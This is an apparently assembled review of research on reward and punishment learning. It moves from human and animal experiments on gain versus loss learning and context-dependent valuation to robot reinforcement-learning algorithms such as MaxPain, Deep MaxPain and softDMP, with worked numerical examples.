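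Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2021), in *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors*, found the same balance in 20 patients with epilepsy, who chose correctly on 71.4% of gain trials and 71.5% of loss trials. But the patients took longer to choose on loss trials (1.09 seconds) than on gain trials (0.70 seconds). According to *Human thalamic low-frequency oscillations correlate with expected value and outcomes*, this slowing is consistent across studies, and researchers attribute it to a Pavlovian bias.

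### Drugs, brain damage and electrodes

If gains and losses had separate learners, a drug or an injury could impair one and spare the other. Pessiglione and colleagues tested this in 2006 with gain pairs and loss pairs of pictures in the same session. Three separate groups of volunteers took L-DOPA, the dopamine blocker haloperidol or a placebo (*Computational psychopharmacology*). The doses were 100 mg of L-DOPA and 1 mg of haloperidol (*Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease*). The L-DOPA group chose the more rewarding picture more often than the haloperidol group and had larger reward prediction errors in the striatum. The drugs made no such difference for the loss pairs.

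This result is now routinely cited as evidence for a dopamine system that learns only about rewards, but it has proved hard to repeat. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* used the same task with larger doses, 150 mg of L-DOPA and 2 mg of haloperidol. It found no credible evidence that L-DOPA improved learning or that either drug changed prediction errors in the ventral striatum. Instead, both drugs reduced how much evidence the men gathered before responding. This shared effect makes sense if haloperidol at this dose acts mainly on the dopamine neurons' own receptors and so raises dopamine in the striatum. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* separated choosing from learning by testing people without feedback, and L-DOPA had no effect on how they used the gain and loss values they had learned. The pooled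 drug studies of Mkrtchian and colleagues do link dopamine with reward learning but not punishment learning, though the effect is small. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia* cites a study in which dopamine drugs affected learning about unpleasant events in the same direction as learning about rewards.

A drug that affects only reward learning is compatible with a single learning system that dopamine helps more in some situations than in others. The case for two systems is stronger if something else impairs only punishment learning. In 2012 Palminteri and different colleagues reported that damage to the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep in the side of the brain, had this effect. Gueguen and colleagues, who used the same task, add that a learning model captured the deficit as reduced sensitivity to the size of losses. The 2012 study also found a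 selective deficit in punishment learning in patients with Huntington's disease, which damages the dorsal (upper) striatum.

Reduced sensitivity to losses does not by itself imply a second value store. The insula could measure how bad a loss is and pass that measurement to a single learner for both gains and losses. If insula damage caused a loss of -1 to reach the learner as -0.3, for example, the learner would learn poorly only in loss pairs, even though it was intact.

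Gueguen and colleagues recorded from 1,694 sites inside the brains of patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the origin of their seizures. They measured fast electrical activity, between 50 and 150 cycles per second, which tracks the firing of nearby neurons. From each patient's choices they estimated a reward prediction error in the gain pairs and a punishment prediction error in the loss pairs. The punishment error was positive when a loss was worse than expected.

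Of the four regions with clear signals, two tracked reward errors more strongly: the ventromedial prefrontal and lateral orbitofrontal cortex, both low in the front of the brain. The other two, the anterior insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, tracked punishment errors more strongly. In each region, activity rose with the outcome, whether a win or a loss, and fell with the expectation. Losing money therefore produced a different signal from failing to win it. Gueguen and colleagues point out that if the brain coded only the sign of the error, an omitted reward and a punishment would produce the same signal, and other regions could not tell them apart.

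The division was only partial, since the insula and dorsolateral cortex also responded to reward errors, though more weakly. Clinicians placed the electrodes according to clinical need, so there were no recordings from the ventral striatum, which is central to most theories of reward learning. The statistics also pooled sites across patients, so it is less certain that another 20 people would show the same regional pattern.

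A recent experiment on rats suggests that reward and punishment signals meet early. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, measured the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons and the inhibitory signals reaching them. Both rose briefly after rewards and after shocks triggered by the rats' own responses. The dopamine neurons responded more to rewards, while early in punishment the inhibitory input responded more to shocks. If, during the first punishment sessions, the researchers blocked this inhibition or activated the dopamine neurons directly, the rats remained insensitive to punishment afterwards. The same interventions in later sessions did not have this effect. In this experiment, punishment reached the dopamine system as an inhibitory signal that the rats needed early in learning.

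### One channel with a moving reference point

Palminteri and colleagues proposed that people learn how good a situation is overall and judge each outcome against it. Their model keeps one Q-value per picture and one context value V(s) for each pair s. After a choice of picture a with outcome r, it computes

δ = r - V(s) - Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

and the context value follows the average outcome of the pair:

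V(s) ← V(s) + α_V [r̄ - V(s)]

If the person sees the outcomes of both pictures, r̄ is their average. If the person sees only the chosen picture's outcome, the model averages that outcome with the other picture's current Q-value. V(s) therefore estimates what someone who picked at random would get. It does not rise as the person gets better at choosing, unlike the critic's value in an actor-critic model such as OpAL.

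As with Jaskir and Frank's critic, V settles at -0.5 in the loss pair, so an avoided loss counts as 0 - (-0.5) = +0.5. If Q(C) is 0 and the learning rate is 0.2, one avoided loss raises Q(C) to 0.1. With V fixed at its true value, Q settles at 0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25 for A, -0.25 for B, -0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25 for C and -0.25 for D, so the two pairs are now equally easy to learn.

But the model no longer distinguishes winning from not losing, so it rates C above B, the odd preference that Jaskir and Frank also simulated. Palminteri and colleagues tested for this after the last learning session. They showed the volunteers every possible pair of that session's eight pictures, including pairs that had never appeared together, and asked which picture had the higher value, giving no feedback. During learning, each kind of pair had come in two versions, one that revealed only the chosen picture's outcome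 and one that revealed both outcomes. The table shows how often people and the fitted models chose each picture.

| Picture | Average payoff | People, chosen outcome shown | People, both shown | Absolute model, both shown | Context-value model, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +37.5 cents | 78% | 83% | 91% | 83% |
| B | +12.5 cents | 51% | 40% | 66% | 38% |
| C | -12.5 cents | 45% | 61% | 37% | 62% |
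| D | -37.5 cents | 25% | 17% | 8% | 16% |

People preferred C to B only when they had seen both outcomes. When they had seen only the outcome of their own choice, they chose the two pictures about equally often. They also chose A much more often than C, although the fully learned model assigns them equal value.

The fitted model still matches because its context values fall short of the true ones. The gain and loss pairs should have context values 50 cents apart, but the fitted values were 33.6 cents apart when both outcomes were visible and 22.4 cents apart otherwise. If the fitted values lie evenly around zero, the first gap gives V = ±16.8, which puts A at 20.7, C at +4.3 and B at -4.3. The second gives V = ±11.2, which puts B at 1.3 and C at -1.3, close to a tie. A learner that adjusts partway to its context therefore reproduces both columns of choices, and seeing the unchosen outcome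 only helps it adjust further.

The volunteers did the learning task in a brain scanner. When they saw only the outcome of the option they chose, the anterior insula responded to losses and the ventral striatum to wins, which fits two opposed systems. When they saw the outcomes of both options, the insula stopped responding to losses and the ventral striatum began to respond to avoided losses. Palminteri and colleagues conclude that the brain starts with two opposed channels for outcomes and relies less on the punishment channel once it has a good reference point. In the recordings of Gueguen and colleagues, the contrast between regions stayed the same from early to late in learning. Their patients saw only the outcome of the picture they chose, and the scanner results in that condition also fit two systems.

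The word "loss" is part of the difficulty. *When Is a Loss a Loss?* (Seymour, Maruyama and De Martino, 2015) argues that it covers both punishments that arrive and rewards that fail to arrive. Imaging studies had disagreed about whether activity in the striatum rises or falls with losses, and the paper attributes the disagreement to studies that treated the two events as one. In the pictures above, D brings losses that arrive and B mostly brings wins that fail to arrive, but both events produce a relative outcome of -0.5 in the context-value model.

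### Rescaled outcomes and reached goals

A reference point corrects for whether a situation is good or bad, but stakes also differ in size. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, gave 60 people pairs of pictures to choose between. Some pairs offered gains and others losses, of either €1 or 10 cents. People learned gain and loss pairs equally well and did slightly better with the larger stakes. Afterwards they chose the better picture of the 10-cent gain pair, worth 7.5 cents on average, 71% of the times it appeared, but the worse picture of the €1 gain pair, worth 25 cents, only 41% of the time. They also preferred the better picture of the 10-cent loss pair to the worse picture of the 10-cent gain pair, as in the earlier experiment.

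Bavard and colleagues explained this with a learner that rescales outcomes:

R_rel = r / |V| + max(0, -V / |V|)

where V is the first non-zero outcome the person meets in that pair. In the 10-cent loss pair V is -0.1, so an avoided loss counts as 0 + 1 = 1 and a loss as -1 + 1 = 0. Every pair ends up on the same scale from 0 to 1. Full rescaling fitted people about as badly as none, so the best model mixed the two:

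R = ω R_rel + (1 - ω) r

With ω = 0.5, a 10-cent win is worth 0.55 and a €1 win is worth 1. The better 10-cent picture then averages 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.41 and the worse €1 picture averages 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is consistent with people's choices. A version that rescaled values only during choice, and not during learning, fitted worst. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) also points to the learning stage, using different data. When what counts as a reward depends on a current goal, people learn less well mainly because of how they update values, not how they choose.

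In 2021 the same group replaced the first formula with one called range adaptation, which uses the lowest and highest outcomes of a context:

R = (r - r_min) / (r_max - r_min)

In an experiment with only gains, 800 people chose between a picture worth 2.5 points on average, which had been the worse of its pair, and one worth 0.75, which had been the better of its pair. They chose the more valuable picture only 42% of the time.

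Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, doubt that people rescale anything. In their account, a person who picks the best available option has reached a goal, and this adds a fixed reward. The learner receives

R = ω g + (1 - ω) r

where g is 1 if the choice turned out best and 0 if not. For Bavard and colleagues' 2018 task this equals the mixed formula exactly, although the explanation is different. The next table gives what each account passes to the learner, if the stake is 1 and the other picture brought the opposite outcome.

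| Account | Win | Missed win | Avoided loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Context value, fully learned | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Range adaptation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal plus outcome, ω = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | -0.5 |

If outcomes were split by sign after range adaptation, the loss channel would receive nothing, even from a picture that loses money three times out of four. If they were split after a context value was applied, it would receive missed wins along with real losses.

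Molinaro and Collins compared the accounts on existing data and found that none was clearly best. The goal account best described an estimated 34% of the 800 participants, and range adaptation 19%. In the 2018 data, range adaptation best described 52% and the goal account 45%. In a third data set with gains and losses, from Gold and colleagues, the goal account best described 50% and range adaptation 39%.

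They then designed an experiment to tell the two apart and registered their predictions in advance. Fifty people learned about two sets of three pictures, with the pictures in each set worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. The middle picture in the first set often appeared with only the worst picture, so it was often the right choice, while the one in the second set often appeared with only the best picture and was usually the wrong choice. Range adaptation gives both middle pictures the same value, because both sets run from 14 to 86. When people later saw the two side by side, they chose the first 76% of the time, and they rated it at 56 points and the other at 39. A second sample and a control experiment gave the same result. All the outcomes were gains, so the experiment favours an explanation based on goals over range adaptation but doesn't show how people learn from punishment.

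Other researchers still use rescaling. The model in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, from March 2026, values each outcome partly by its position in the range of the whole task and partly by that in the range of the current trial.

### Plain rewards and the habit of repeating a choice

People may prefer C to B in the test because they chose C more often earlier, and not because of how they value outcomes. In Palminteri and colleagues' experiment, each pair appeared 24 times. When both outcomes were visible, people chose C on 86% of loss trials, or about 21 times, and B on 17% of gain trials, or about 4 times.

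Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, tested this idea on 351 new participants in nine tasks and on 350 from six published data sets, including the gain and loss data of Bavard and colleagues. In one task, two pictures each gave a reward 70% of the time, but one belonged to a pair shown 50 times and the other to a pair shown 30 times, so that people would choose the first more often. Across the tasks, people came to prefer options they had chosen more often, rated them higher and felt more certain about them. A model that combined ordinary reward learning with a tendency to repeat choices made in the same context outperformed every alternative the researchers tested, including context values, several forms of range adaptation and the goal account.

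Their model could also explain Molinaro and Collins's experiment, which was not among the six data sets. Participants picked the favoured middle picture far more often during learning, so repetition and reaching goals would both favour it. Palminteri and colleagues had ruled out pure habit because people chose A and C about equally often during learning but later preferred A. That result does not rule out a model that combines habit with reward learning.

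A tendency to repeat the previous choice may also help with the original puzzle. When Gueguen and colleagues fitted a plain Q-learner to their patients' choices, the model learned gains more easily than losses. Adding a third parameter that favoured the previous choice improved the fit and brought the model's performance in the gain and loss conditions closer together. An agent with this tendency is less likely to abandon C after an early loss.

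A suitable starting expectation also removes the handicap. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (Carvalheiro, Queirazza and colleagues, 2026) modelled Q-values as starting at -0.5 for loss pairs and 0.5 for gain pairs, which fitted people better than starting at 0 when both kinds of pair appeared together. In the loss pair, C then rises to -0.25 while an untried D stays at -0.5. In the gain pair, A rises to 0.75 while an untried B stays at 0.5, so the gap is 0.25 in both pairs. This learner has absolute values, one channel and no moving reference point. It still could not prefer C to B in the final test, so that test is stronger evidence than equal performance during learning.

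Carvalheiro and colleagues also question whether people learn equally well from gains and losses. Their 102 participants completed blocks with only gain pairs, only loss pairs, or one of each. In the mixed blocks, people learned the gain pairs better and learned faster from reward prediction errors. A second experiment, with 26 people in a scanner, found larger reward prediction errors in the caudate, part of the striatum, when losses were present. Rewards did not improve learning about losses in either experiment.

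Neither simple design easily explains this one-way effect. Two channels that never interact would learn about gains equally well whether or not losses are present. A single reference point for the whole block should drop when losses are present and make wins feel larger, as Carvalheiro and colleagues suggest. But by the same logic, it should rise when wins are present and make losses feel worse.

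### What choices can settle

No picture in these experiments can lead to both wins and losses, so either Q+ or Q- is always zero for each picture. A single learner that scales wins and losses differently can therefore match two channels, even if the channels learn at different speeds, as long as it can use different learning rates for gain and loss pairs. Palminteri and colleagues tried different learning rates for these pairs, and the context-value model still fitted better. So a single learner and a pair of channels both fail the final test if they learn only from raw outcomes.

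Subtracting the context value from each outcome repairs either design. A two-channel agent then sorts the results by sign. For picture C the relative outcome is +0.5 on 75% of trials and -0.5 on 25%, so Q+ is 0.375 and Q- is -0.125. Their sum is 0.25, the value that a single channel learns from the same relative outcomes. If the two channels share a learning rate, their sum matches the single channel's value after every trial, not only in the long run. A tendency to repeat choices can also be added to either design. The final test can therefore reject models in which people learn only absolute values or adapt completely to each context, but it cannot show whether they use one channel or two.

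An experiment would need options that bring both gains and losses. For example, people could learn about one picture that wins 10 and loses 12 and another that does nothing, and then be told that losses no longer count. A learner with separate stores can switch to the first picture at once, because it still has the stored gain of 10. A learner that kept only the net value of -2 has to try the picture again to find out that it is now better. Carvalheiro and colleagues kept gains and losses on separate pictures so that they could study each kind of learning by itself, and the other picture experiments did the same. Even a quick switch could have another explanation, because a person who remembers individual wins and losses could work out the new value without having stored either total.

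## MaxPain: learning the worst case alongside the best case

People's choices alone rarely show whether they learn from gains and losses in one channel or two, but an engineer can build a robot either way and compare the results. *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning* (Okada, 2004) reports an early such comparison, using a scheme that Okada and two colleagues had published in 2001.

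### Two critics in an office robot

Okada's robot is an actor-critic learner with two critics. One predicts rewards and the other predicts punishments, and each has its own prediction error and its own discount factor. Okada writes punishments as positive numbers. If they are negative instead, the robot combines the two errors like this:

utility = δ+ + δ-

interest = |δ+| + |δ-|

Like an ordinary prediction error, utility raises or lowers the actor's preference p for the action the robot has just taken. Interest sets how random the robot's choices are, because the robot picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(p/interest). If a spot brings 3 more gain and 3 more harm than expected, utility is 0 and interest is 6. A learner given only the net outcome would also have a prediction error of 0, but it would have no measure of interest. If the robot's preferences for two actions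 are 2 and 1, it picks the preferred one 54% of the time at an interest of 6, compared with 88% at an interest of 0.5. It therefore explores most where its predictions are wrong, even if the errors in gain and harm cancel.

Okada set the discount factor at 0.9 for rewards and 0.1 for punishments. A goal three steps away therefore keeps 73% of its value, while a collision at the same distance keeps 0.1%. He argued that a higher discount factor for punishments would make the robot avoid too many places and leave it little room to search, but said that a robot in an uncertain environment or facing a dead end needs a higher one so that it keeps its distance.

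The robot, a cylinder 60 cm wide, had to cross an office, either the long way through a wide passage or by a shortcut through a gap of about 95 cm. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 5, a collision gave a penalty of 1 and ended the run, and each step gave a penalty of 0.01. Okada trained the robot on a database of real sensor readings. After about 150 training epochs, an ordinary actor-critic learner took the long way at least 95% of the time. The learner with two critics tried both routes equally often until about epoch 400, then came to favour the shortcut and earned more reward per step. It reached the goal on 80 to 90% of test runs, slightly less often than the ordinary learner eventually did. When Okada loaded what the two-critic learner had learned into the real robot, the robot reached the goal by the shortcut in seven of ten runs and collided in the other three.

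Two critics made this robot more efficient but no safer. The comparison also can't show which change helped, because the two-critic learner combined a separate punishment estimate, a shorter horizon for punishment and a new exploration rule.

*Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) describes two related designs. Lowe and Ziemke (2013) updated reward and punishment values independently on a navigation task built from bandit choices. The punishment value inhibited the reward value, and two other parameters influenced how often the agent explored. Balkenius and Winberg added a "Punish" module to an actor-critic learner in a maze, showing that a punishment channel can represent the world differently from a reward channel. The critic used the agent's position, while the Punish module used the pattern of obstacles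 around the agent and suppressed actions that had led to punishment in that exact pattern. This reduced the number of steps the agent needed to solve the maze.

### The algorithm

Okada's critics both estimate what the robot's current behaviour will bring. Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour, in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, kept two estimates and gave them opposite backups. Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns the best case for gains and the worst case for losses. It then scales the two predictions and combines them to choose an action. If the mixing weight w lies between 0 and 1, a simple version looks like this:

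```
set Q+(s, a) = 0 and Q-(s, a) = 0 for all states and actions
in each state s:
    for each action a:  score(a) = w Q+(s, a) + (1 - w) Q-(s, a)
    take the action with the highest score, or now and then a random one
    observe the reward R and the next state s'
    r+ = max(R, 0)
    r- = min(R, 0)
    Q+(s, a) ← Q+(s, a) + α [r+ + γ max Q+(s', a') - Q+(s, a)]
    Q-(s, a) ← Q-(s, a) + α [r- + γ min Q-(s', a') - Q-(s, a)]
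```

The max and the min are both 0 if the episode has ended. Each channel can have its own learning rate α and discount factor γ. If pain is written as a positive number, the min becomes a max over pain, which fits the algorithm's name.

### A corridor with a staircase

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of four cells. From cell 1, it can leave through a door with no reward or loss. From cell 4, it can dock at a charger for a reward of 10 or fall down a staircase beyond the cell for a loss of 10. All three outcomes end the run. Every move works as intended, and the discount factor is 0.9 for both channels. The table compares the fully learned loss values under each backup.

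| Cell | Towards the stairs, best case | Towards the stairs, worst case | Away from the stairs, best case | Away from the stairs, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | -7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | -8.10 | 0 | -6.56 |
| 3 | 0 | -9.00 | 0 | -7.29 |
| 4 | -10 | -10 | 0 | -8.10 |

With a best-case backup, the stairs affect only one action, the step over the edge. In cell 3 the robot can always turn round, so the best case is no harm. A worst-case backup gives every cell a negative value, and moving away from the stairs scores better than moving closer.

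The loss also spreads quickly to earlier steps. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the robot falls on its first run. The loss value of the final step becomes -5, and no other loss value changes. On its second run the robot walks to cell 4 and docks safely. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 now has a target of 0.9 × (-5) = -4.5, so its value falls to -2.25. On the third run the step from cell 2 falls to about -1, and on the fourth the step from cell 1 falls to about -0.5. After one fall and three safe runs, the loss value at the door is already negative. A best-case loss channel would have learned nothing more from those three runs, because none of them included a fall.

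SARSA also propagates danger back to earlier states, but only in proportion to how often the robot slips, whereas the worst-case backup doesn't depend on that frequency.

### The value of seeking pain

The worst-case loss value of a cell is the harm a robot would suffer if it headed for the nearest hazard as fast as it could. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) calls this behaviour the pain-seeking policy. MaxPain learns this policy's value and then "flips" the policy, taking actions with high loss values instead of low ones.

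Flipping works because of discounting. Moving from cell 3 to cell 2 is better than moving to cell 4 only because a pain-seeking robot would need longer to get back to the stairs from cell 2. Without discounting, every move within the corridor would be worth -10, and the loss channel would not favour either direction until the robot reached the door or the charger.

Wang and Uchibe illustrated the difference between best-case and worst-case backups in a U-shaped maze on a 9 × 9 grid. Hitting a wall gave a reward of -0.1, there were no positive rewards, and the agent could also stand still. They calculated the exact values with a discount factor of 0.9. Best-case backups gave a value of 0 in every cell. Worst-case backups gave -1 along the walls, -0.9 one step further in, and -0.81 in the safest cells. The value of -1 comes from hitting the wall on every step forever, -0.1/(1 - 0.9), and each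 step away from the wall multiplies it by 0.9. The worst-case values therefore give the distance to the nearest wall.

MaxPain's worst case includes the agent's own bad choices, while most work on risk considers only bad luck. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies an agent that maximises the lowest total reward it could end up with. It assumes the worst about which state comes next, but it still chooses its own best action. In the corridor, where every move works, this agent would walk to the charger. It would stay away only if the floor were slippery and a step into cell 4 could end on the stairs. MaxPain's loss channel gives the same values whether the robot could fall by accident or would have to walk over the edge deliberately.

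### Early exploration

At the start of training, the robot has found no reward, so Q+ is 0 everywhere and only the loss channel affects its choices. A best-case loss channel gives it a reason to turn back only at the edge, where one random move can make it fall. A worst-case channel gives it a reason to turn back earlier, and from two cells further away it would take three bad random moves in a row to fall.

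The worst-case backup also makes untried actions more attractive. Loss values start at 0 and can only go down, and under a worst-case backup even a harmless move near a hazard becomes negative. Actions the robot has never taken stay at 0, so they look better. Under a best-case backup, a harmless move also stays at 0, so the loss values give the robot no reason to choose an untried action instead.

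Wang and Uchibe's maze shows both effects, though each learner was run only once. When the agents had to learn by trial and error, the best-case learner wandered at random throughout training. The worst-case learner soon learned to reach the goal quickly and hit the walls less. It later settled in two of the safest cells and stayed there for long periods. This wasn't a mistake, since the goal brought no reward, but it shows how a loss channel behaves when nothing counteracts it.

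Elfwing and Seymour tested the complete algorithm in a grid world and on a delayed version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. MaxPain improved performance in both, and made early exploration and learning substantially better and much safer. They argue for MaxPain on the grounds that best-case predictions, as in Q-learning, do not always lead to the safest behaviour. The results support this, but a single-channel learner can also depart from strict best-case prediction, as SARSA does in the cliff-walking task.

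In another test, Wang and Uchibe used a row of 21 cells with a penalty of 0.1 at each end and tried backups ranging from the maximum, through the average, to the minimum. The minimum spread the penalties most steeply from the ends towards the middle, but a softened maximum also spread them inwards to some extent. So here too, some of the benefit may come from giving up the strict maximum rather than from using the worst case itself.

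Lee and Seymour's *Decision-making in brains and robots* argues that brains work in a similar way. It cites evidence that people and animals track best-case and worst-case actions separately when they form habits, and that the brain combines the two systems by simply scaling their outputs. Seymour helped design MaxPain, so this support is not independent. The picture experiments on avoidance could not test the idea because each trial had only one step.

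### Refusing a safe charger

In the corridor, the best plan from cell 1 is to walk to cell 4 and dock, which carries no risk. An ordinary Q-learner assigns this plan a value of 7.29. MaxPain gives the first step a gain value of 7.29 and a loss value of -7.29, so the step scores 7.29 × (2w - 1). Leaving through the door scores 0, so the robot goes in only if w is above 0.5. Below that, it leaves without charging, and a robot that starts in cell 3 walks away from the charger and out of the door.

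The threshold depends on how bad the fall is, even though the robot would never need to fall. If the penalty for falling is 20, w has to be above 0.67, and if it is 100, above 0.91. Only docking is unaffected, because its loss value is 0, so a robot already in cell 4 docks at any positive weight. As in the two-room example, a MaxPain agent refuses safe opportunities when an avoidable harm lies near them and it has somewhere safer to go.

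Dividing each channel's values by the largest absolute value in that channel would put both channels on the same scale and fix the threshold at 0.5, whatever the penalty for a fall. But the agent would then treat a fall with a penalty of 100 exactly like one with a penalty of 10.

Okada's short horizon for punishment is another possible remedy. With a discount factor of 0.1 for losses, equal weights and a fall penalty of 10, the first step has a loss value of only -0.01, and the robot reaches the charger. If the penalty is 100, the robot moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 without ever charging or leaving. In cell 3, moving towards the charger has a gain value of 9 and a loss value of -10, for a total of -1, while moving back totals 7.19. In cell 2, moving forward totals 7.1 and moving back 6.55. To reach the charger, the robot needs a weight on gains above about 0.85, which is only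 slightly better than 0.91.

### Punishment in the reward or in the input

Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter tested another way to use harm signals. They trained a simulated arm of the humanoid robot NAO, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint, to bring its hand within 10 mm of a target. A joint risks damage near the end of its range. One version of the arm received only reward. Another received a single number that combined reward with a punishment for joint strain. In another version, the network received the strain signal as an extra input, and the reward did not change. The researchers call this nociception, after the detection of damage in the body. They used a genetic algorithm to tune each version's settings.

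*The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) compares four formulas for how the signal grows as a joint nears its limit. The table gives the results for a smooth exponential formula, and lower is better in every column.

| | Reward only | Punishment in the reward | Strain signal as input |
|---|---|---|---|
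| Position error after learning | 39 mm | 24 mm | 32 mm |
| Total error during learning | 1.17 m | 1.99 m | 1.12 m |
| Joint strain after learning | 3.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Total joint strain during learning | 95 | 136 | 88 |

Punishment seems to have made the trained arm gentler and more accurate, but Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the arms trained with punishment and the one trained with reward only. The arm learned more slowly with all four punishment formulas, and punishment strained its joints more during training. With an exponential formula that starts abruptly, strain after learning was 4.9, worse than with no punishment. An earlier study by Tamosiunaite and colleagues had found that punishing joint limits speeds up learning. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that this result was due to luck, because the study used a single pair of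 starting position and target at a time and no systematic tuning.

They attribute the slow learning to the information lost by combining reward and punishment into one number. Their learning algorithm may also have contributed, because it updates the actor only after a positive prediction error. A punishment therefore lowers the critic's expectations but never directly pushes the arm away from the action that caused it. MaxPain, by contrast, lowers an action's score as soon as the action brings a punishment. None of the experiments tested a separate loss channel, so they cannot show whether one would have avoided the slowdown.

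## Deep versions of MaxPain on navigating robots

MaxPain uses tables to store a gain value and a loss value for every action in every state. A robot that steers by camera rarely receives the same image twice, so it cannot look up its state in a table. Jiexin Wang, Stefan Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe replaced the tables with neural networks in two papers, from 2018 and 2021, and called the result Deep MaxPain. Wang and Uchibe revised the design in 2024 as softDMP and again in June 2026 as klDMP.

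### Deep MaxPain

The 2021 network combines a camera image with distance readings from a laser scanner and estimates Q+ and Q- for each movement the robot can make. The backups are the same as in MaxPain. But MaxPain adds the two weighted values of each action, whereas Deep MaxPain, according to Wang and Uchibe, turns each set of values into a policy and mixes the two policies:

goal(a|s) ∝ exp(η Q+(s, a))

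avoid(a|s) ∝ exp(η Q-(s, a))

behaviour(a|s) = w goal(a|s) + (1 - w) avoid(a|s)

The goal-seeking sub-policy favours actions with high gain values, and the pain-avoiding sub-policy favours actions with loss values close to zero. The positive number η sets how strongly each sub-policy favours its best action, and w is the mixing weight.

Mixing policies limits the influence of a very large penalty. With w = 0.5, the goal-seeking sub-policy controls half of the robot's choices, whether the penalty for a fall is 10 or 100. But the mixture can miss a good compromise. Suppose going forward has a gain value of 10 and a loss value of -10, backing away has 0 and 0, and going sideways has 8 and -1. With equal weights, MaxPain scores these actions 0, 0 and 3.5, so the robot goes sideways. With Deep MaxPain and η = 1, it goes forward 44% of the time, backs away 37% of the time and goes sideways only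 19% of the time.

The designer can fix w or let it depend on the situation. In their later robot experiments, Wang and Uchibe used hard-max weighting, in which the robot follows the goal-seeking sub-policy if the gain value of its current state is larger than the size of the loss value, and the pain-avoiding one otherwise.

In the robot mazes, the goal gives +5 and each collision -0.5, and in 2024 the discount factors were 0.99 for gains and 0.9 for losses. A robot that hit a wall on every step forever would collect -0.5/(1 - 0.9) = -5, so the values in both channels can reach a magnitude of 5. If the goal is 20 steps away, the gain value is 5 × 0.99^19 = 4.13. The loss value is -5 beside a wall, -4.5 one step from it and -4.05 two steps from it, so the robot heads for the goal only if it is at least two steps from the wall. If the goal is 40 steps away, the gain value is 3.38, and the robot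 must be at least four steps from the wall. In a corridor too narrow for that, the pain-avoiding sub-policy stays in control.

Other researchers also divided navigation between two networks in the same year as the first Deep MaxPain paper. *Danger-aware Weighted Advantage Composition of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation* (2018) uses a Goal Network and an Avoidance Network, on the grounds that learning both skills at once is slow and difficult. Wang and Uchibe did not compare their later algorithms with this method.

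### softDMP: softer backups and two memories

A maximum or minimum depends on a single action, so one bad estimate can distort it. SoftDMP replaces both with the soft backup from soft Q-learning, (1/η) log(average of exp(η Q)). This is a soft maximum when η is positive, and Wang and Uchibe also allow negative values, which make it a soft minimum. The table shows the result for a state with two actions whose loss values are 0 and -10.

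| η | Backed-up loss value | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | 0 | maximum |
| 1 | -0.7 | soft maximum |
| 0.1 | -3.8 | soft maximum |
| 0 | -5 | average |
| -0.1 | -6.2 | soft minimum |
| -1 | -9.3 | soft minimum |
| -∞ | -10 | minimum |

SoftDMP uses a positive η for gains and a negative η of the same size for losses.

The other change concerns the data the networks learn from, which are random batches drawn from a replay buffer of past steps. The loss channel estimates what would happen if the robot sought out pain, but a robot that partly follows the pain-avoiding sub-policy rarely does so. Most of the buffer is therefore useless to the loss channel, and its values may never become accurate.

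SoftDMP therefore keeps one buffer for each channel and sorts every step with a formula:

D = seek(a|s) / [seek(a|s) + goal(a|s)]

Here seek(a|s) is the probability that the pain-seeking sub-policy would take the action the robot took. The step goes into the loss buffer with probability D and into the gain buffer otherwise. If the pain-seeking sub-policy takes an action 80% of the time and the goal-seeking one 20% of the time, D is 0.8. Wang and Uchibe took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to tell real data from fakes. The classifier D needs no separate training because the formula uses policies the robot already has.

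The formula does not depend on what happened on the step. Suppose the shortest route to the goal clips a corner, and both sub-policies choose the same movement there with probability 0.9. D is 0.5, so about half of the collisions at that corner go into the gain buffer, and the loss channel never trains on them.

### The 2024 robot mazes

Wang and Uchibe tested softDMP on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. The robot had to find a red cylinder in a U-shaped maze, a T-shaped maze and a three-room maze. They measured how many steps the robot took and how often it hit a wall, averaged over five runs of each method. The single-channel baselines were DQN and soft Q-learning.

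SoftDMP generally beat Deep MaxPain on both measures, just as soft Q-learning beat DQN. Two buffers usually worked better than one, but in the three-room maze they gave shorter routes but more collisions than one buffer. The two-buffer version also got worse for a while midway through learning in that maze. Wang and Uchibe suspect overfitting, because the robot collects less and less useful data about harm as it spends more time reaching the goal.

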